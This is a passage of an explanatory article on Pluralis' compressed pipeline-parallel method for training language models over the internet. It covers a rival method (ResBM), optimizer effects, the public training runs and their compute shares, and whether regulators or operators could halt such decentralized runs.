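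Even if the advantage is real, regularization is a doubtful explanation for it. Regularizers help most when a model sees the same text many times and begins to memorize it. OpenWebText contains billions of tokens, so a 12-hour run would have used only a small part of it, and only once. WikiText has around 100 million tokens in its larger version. It is the only one of the three datasets that the run could have gone through twice, and the advantage was smallest there. The researchers also cite the 8-billion-parameter run as a possible example, but its results are training losses, which a regularizer would normally raise.

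A simpler possibility is that the method changes how the model trains early on. The projection matrices start from different values, and the feed-forward ones use shared step sizes. Either change could speed up the first few thousand steps, as could a learning rate that happened to suit the confined model better. Training an ordinary model with the same shared step sizes would test part of this, but the paper reports no such run.

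## How other researchers and later training runs have tested it

NeurIPS accepted the paper as a poster in 2025 under its new title, *Subspace Networks*, but peer reviewers rarely rerun experiments of this size. The closest outside test comes from Macrocosmos, a company building its own system for training over the internet.

### A rival method with a learned bottleneck

Aboudib and colleagues at Macrocosmos published ResBM, short for Residual Bottleneck Model, in April 2026. At each stage boundary, a small learned encoder shrinks each token's 4,096 numbers to 32 or 40, and a decoder on the next machine expands them again. Bian and colleagues' autoencoder did much the same at tenfold compression. ResBM handles the skip connection separately: it keeps the first 32 or 40 numbers of the running sum, adds them to the encoder's output, and pads them with zeros on the next machine, so a narrow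 skip path runs uninterrupted through the whole model. The encoders and decoders add about 3.3% to the parameter count and train like any other weights, so ResBM needs neither the modified AdamW nor the Grassmann updates.

ResBM is stricter in that its stages can't look up a token's fixed embedding, so the bottleneck also has to carry the token's identity.

Aboudib and colleagues found no official code for the Pluralis method, so they wrote their own version. They trained it and ResBM on C4, using a 2-billion-parameter model with the same depth and width as the one in the original paper. ResBM reached a lower loss than their version of the Pluralis method at both 100-fold and 128-fold compression, whether they trained both with AdamW or both with Muon.

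That comparison is only weak evidence against the Pluralis method, because it appears only as loss curves, without final figures, and a competitor has more reason to tune its own method than its rival's. Janson and colleagues' attempt also showed how easily a reimplementation can fail to be lossless. Snewin lists a 2025 code repository for Pluralis' first public run, which used the method, so a test against Pluralis' own code may have been possible. Snewin also mentions a successful outside replication at 1 billion parameters but gives no figures for it.

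Aboudib and colleagues then trained ResBM, but not the Pluralis method, on 26 billion tokens, about 65% of the Chinchilla length for a model of this size:

| Model | Optimizer | Final perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | AdamW | 21.75 |
| ResBM, 100-fold | Muon | 21.60 |
| ResBM, 128-fold | Muon | 21.77 |

The compressed models, trained with Muon, kept up with an uncompressed model trained with AdamW. But in the same team's tests, an uncompressed model learned faster with Muon than with AdamW, so an uncompressed model trained with Muon would probably have beaten all three.

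The 12-hour runs allow a fairer comparison because the compressed and uncompressed models all used AdamW. The uncompressed model, trained over fast links, reached a loss of 3.86 (a perplexity of about 47). ResBM reached 4.10 (about 60) at 100-fold compression and 4.05 (about 57) at 128-fold, although it had processed slightly more text. The difference between the two ResBM results is probably noise. The gap with the uncompressed model might have closed later, since the compressed models in the long runs also started slowly and then caught up.

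Even with these caveats, ResBM makes it more believable that a language model can work through a channel about 40 numbers wide, though it does not rule out drawbacks to such a narrow channel.

The speed results were clearer. With AdamW, 128-fold compression made training 12.8 times faster at 80 Mbps, but the gain had disappeared by 800 Mbps. Compression would therefore hardly help on a steady gigabit connection with a model and GPUs like these. Faster GPUs would raise the bandwidth at which compression stops helping.

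### Muon and the low-rank argument

AdamW chooses a step size for each weight separately. Muon makes the singular values of a whole weight matrix's averaged gradient roughly equal before applying it, so the update is about as large in the weak directions as in the strong ones. That would explain why Aboudib and colleagues found higher-rank projection matrices under Muon than under AdamW.

The finding weakens the rank-collapse argument for the Pluralis constraint, because the collapse seems to result partly from using AdamW. Muon trains models faster, but they use more directions than models trained with AdamW, so compressing them to 40 could harm them more.

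The case for the Pluralis method never depended much on rank collapse, and ResBM worked better with Muon than with AdamW. Aboudib and colleagues suggest, in what they call a preliminary interpretation, that Muon keeps more of the bottleneck in use. Their measurements give this only limited support. At 128-fold compression, where the stable rank of a bottleneck matrix can be at most 32, it averaged 14.0 under Muon and 13.2 under AdamW. Only the first layer differed much in Muon's favor, at 20.0 against 10.3, and AdamW's figure was clearly higher in three of the other six layers. Muon may have done better simply because it trains most models faster, compressed or not.

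Muon might suit the Pluralis method because its updates can stay in the method's subspace without the shared step sizes that AdamW needs. Each row of a Muon update is a weighted sum of the rows of the averaged gradient, so if those rows lie in the subspace, as they do for the feed-forward projection matrices, the rows of the update do too.

### The public runs

Pluralis has used the method in three public training runs, in which outside contributors' GPUs held some of the stages:

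| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | 4.9 |
| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 58 |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.8 |

In its list of runs, Pluralis gives 531.8 billion tokens for Pluralis-8B, but 60,000 steps of about 8.4 million tokens each come to roughly 500 billion.

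Node0-7.5B ran for over three weeks on more than 1,700 GPUs. It had 303 active participants, many with less than 100 Mbps of bandwidth. Snewin reports that the loss fell to 2.75 and tracked a centralized baseline, but doesn't specify whether the baseline was an ordinary model.

The run also exposed a weakness in the lossless property. Pluralis found that its Llama models with subspace compression recovered slowly from sudden jumps in the loss, so it adopted a layout that normalizes the output of each part of a layer instead of the input. This normalization multiplies each of a vector's d numbers by its own learned scale, which can move the vector out of the subspace. In the earlier toy model, scales of 2 and 1 would turn (3, 6) into (6, 6), which is off the line through (1, 2), so compression would discard part of it.

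Pluralis fixed this by freezing all the scales at a single constant, so that normalization could change a vector's length but not its direction. Freezing them had little or no effect on learning in its centralized tests. The fix is simple, but anyone who adds the method to a new architecture has to check for similar problems.

Pluralis-8B is by far the most informative of the three runs. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the run and the system behind it. The run lasted 40 days and used 330 contributor nodes, about 60 at a time. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times. Most had consumer GPUs, though 22% had the L40S, a datacenter card. The compression ratio was again 100, with about 51 directions out of 5,120.

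The researchers changed how they impose the constraint by writing each projection matrix as ZUᵀ and training only the thin matrix Z. This keeps the rows in the subspace, so ordinary AdamW works and no machine has to project weights back after each step. They don't mention updating U during training, which the original paper reported as helpful.

The constraint removes more than a quarter of the model's parameters. An unconstrained model of the same shape would have about 12 billion instead of 8.6 billion.

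The run is good evidence that compression solves the bandwidth problem. One uncompressed sequence was 671 megabits in 32-bit numbers and would take 3.4 seconds to send at 200 Mbps, the minimum speed for contributors. Compressed, it would take about 34 milliseconds, less than the 276 milliseconds a typical contributor-hosted stage spent computing on each batch. Contributors with faster connections processed no more batches than those near the minimum.

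Latency mattered more than bandwidth. Throughput fell from 98 to 58 batches per minute between the lowest-latency and highest-latency groups, although the high-latency group also had slower GPUs. The run didn't test 80 Mbps links, and the median contributor had 703 Mbps.

Pluralis-8B processed about 170,000 tokens a second overall. Relative to the nominal peak speed of the GPUs used, its throughput was 63% of what an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B model achieves on H100 datacenter GPUs. This is impressive given that machines kept joining and leaving, but throughput doesn't measure how well the model learned.

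### Pluralis-8B against a centralized run

Avraham and colleagues measured learning by comparing the training loss with that of a reference run on a dedicated cluster with reliable connections. The reference run used the same subspace constraint and the same infrequent averaging between copies of each stage, so the comparison isolates the harm from unreliable, mismatched machines. It can't show whether the constraint itself makes a model worse.

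The reference ran for only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps, and its loss was lower by a margin that Avraham and colleagues call small but don't quantify. Pluralis-8B ended at a loss of 2.41, but its training stopped well before the end of a learning-rate schedule planned for 154,900 steps, when the rate was still above 60% of its peak. Lowering the rate through the end of the schedule usually improves a model, so 2.41 is hard to compare with the losses of finished models. Avraham and colleagues report no benchmark scores.

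*Agora* reports a smaller experiment that may come closer to testing the constraint, in which a 1-billion-parameter model was trained for about 10,000 steps, or 42 billion tokens, with 51-fold compression. The old and new ways of imposing the constraint gave matching loss curves, and both matched a "central reference". If that reference was an ordinary model, this is important evidence that the constraint does little harm at half the headline compression. But *Agora* doesn't specify whether it was an ordinary model, and the reference for the larger run was not one.

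Pluralis has trained a constrained model on 500 billion tokens but has not published the loss of an unconstrained model trained on the same data. Training the unconstrained model would have required a cluster and the money to run it, but no slow links or volunteers.

Pluralis-13B adds little on this point. Pluralis describes it as a systems test, and it was short for its size.

### Who supplied the computing power

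Contributors could host only the five middle stages of Pluralis-8B. Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself, which together held 12 of the 32 layers. It also kept four machines in each middle stage.

Avraham and colleagues don't give Pluralis' overall share of the computing power, but their figures allow an estimate. During the run's steadiest period, the first and last stages had 30% of the pooled computing power. If Pluralis' 20 machines in the middle stages had the same GPUs as its others, its total share in that period was about 56%. Its share over the whole run was a little higher, because it supplied all the machines for the first 5,000 steps.

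A dashboard that Pluralis published in May 2026 showed a share of 92%. That figure apparently dates from when the first contributors were joining, so it isn't representative of the run.

Besides supplying computing power, Pluralis ran the service that admitted contributors, and only its machines averaged the weights within each stage. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that "this run was not decentralized". They also write that no single party ever possesses the full weights. This was true of the contributors, but Pluralis had machines in all seven stages and saved checkpoints of each, so it could have assembled the whole model.

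### Regulating and halting such runs

In December 2025, Epoch AI judged that training over the internet is probably feasible at the scale of the largest models, but doubted that the groups attempting it would gather enough computing power this decade. The largest such runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of what the largest models used. The computation used in these runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet-based runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

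Epoch AI used two older projects to estimate how far that growth could go. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins on their own computers, could have performed 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days at its peak, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. The hardware behind Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations, enough to train a frontier model in 2025. The range is wide because nobody knows whether internet training can attract people by paying them, as Bitcoin did.

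Training Pluralis-8B took 3.1 × 10²² operations, half as many as INTELLECT-1, an earlier data-parallel run by Prime Intellect. Epoch AI includes Pluralis' original 8-billion-parameter experiment among the largest runs, but the experiment's 64 L4 GPUs would have needed about three months at peak speed to perform 6 × 10²² operations.

When Epoch AI wrote, Covenant AI was training the 72-billion-parameter Covenant-72B, a much larger project that used data parallelism. According to Epoch AI, the network performed 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, about 100 times the average rate of Pluralis-8B. Large training runs over the internet therefore don't depend on Pluralis' method.

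For regulators, the important number is the size of the largest model that people can train outside big datacenters, because rules that rely on monitoring datacenters can't reliably cover models below that size. Epoch AI expects that size to grow.

Long's "No-Off Problem", the concern that no single party could halt such a run, does not apply to Pluralis' own runs so far. Pluralis could have stopped Pluralis-8B by switching off its own machines in the first or last stage, or by refusing to renew the short-lived credentials that contributors' machines needed to connect to each other.

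According to Pluralis' *Training Architecture*, machines in the newer design pass activations directly to each other, without separate coordinating programs in between. But the design is less decentralized in how machines find each other, because it uses a central database on Pluralis' own infrastructure. In Pluralis-8B, the machines had kept these contact records among themselves, and lookups became about ten times slower once contributors joined. A central database avoids that delay, but it also gives Pluralis another way to stop a run.

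The code for Agora is public, so another group could start a run that Pluralis has no power to stop. That group could still stop the run itself unless it replaced the central services, which Pluralis hasn't yet done.
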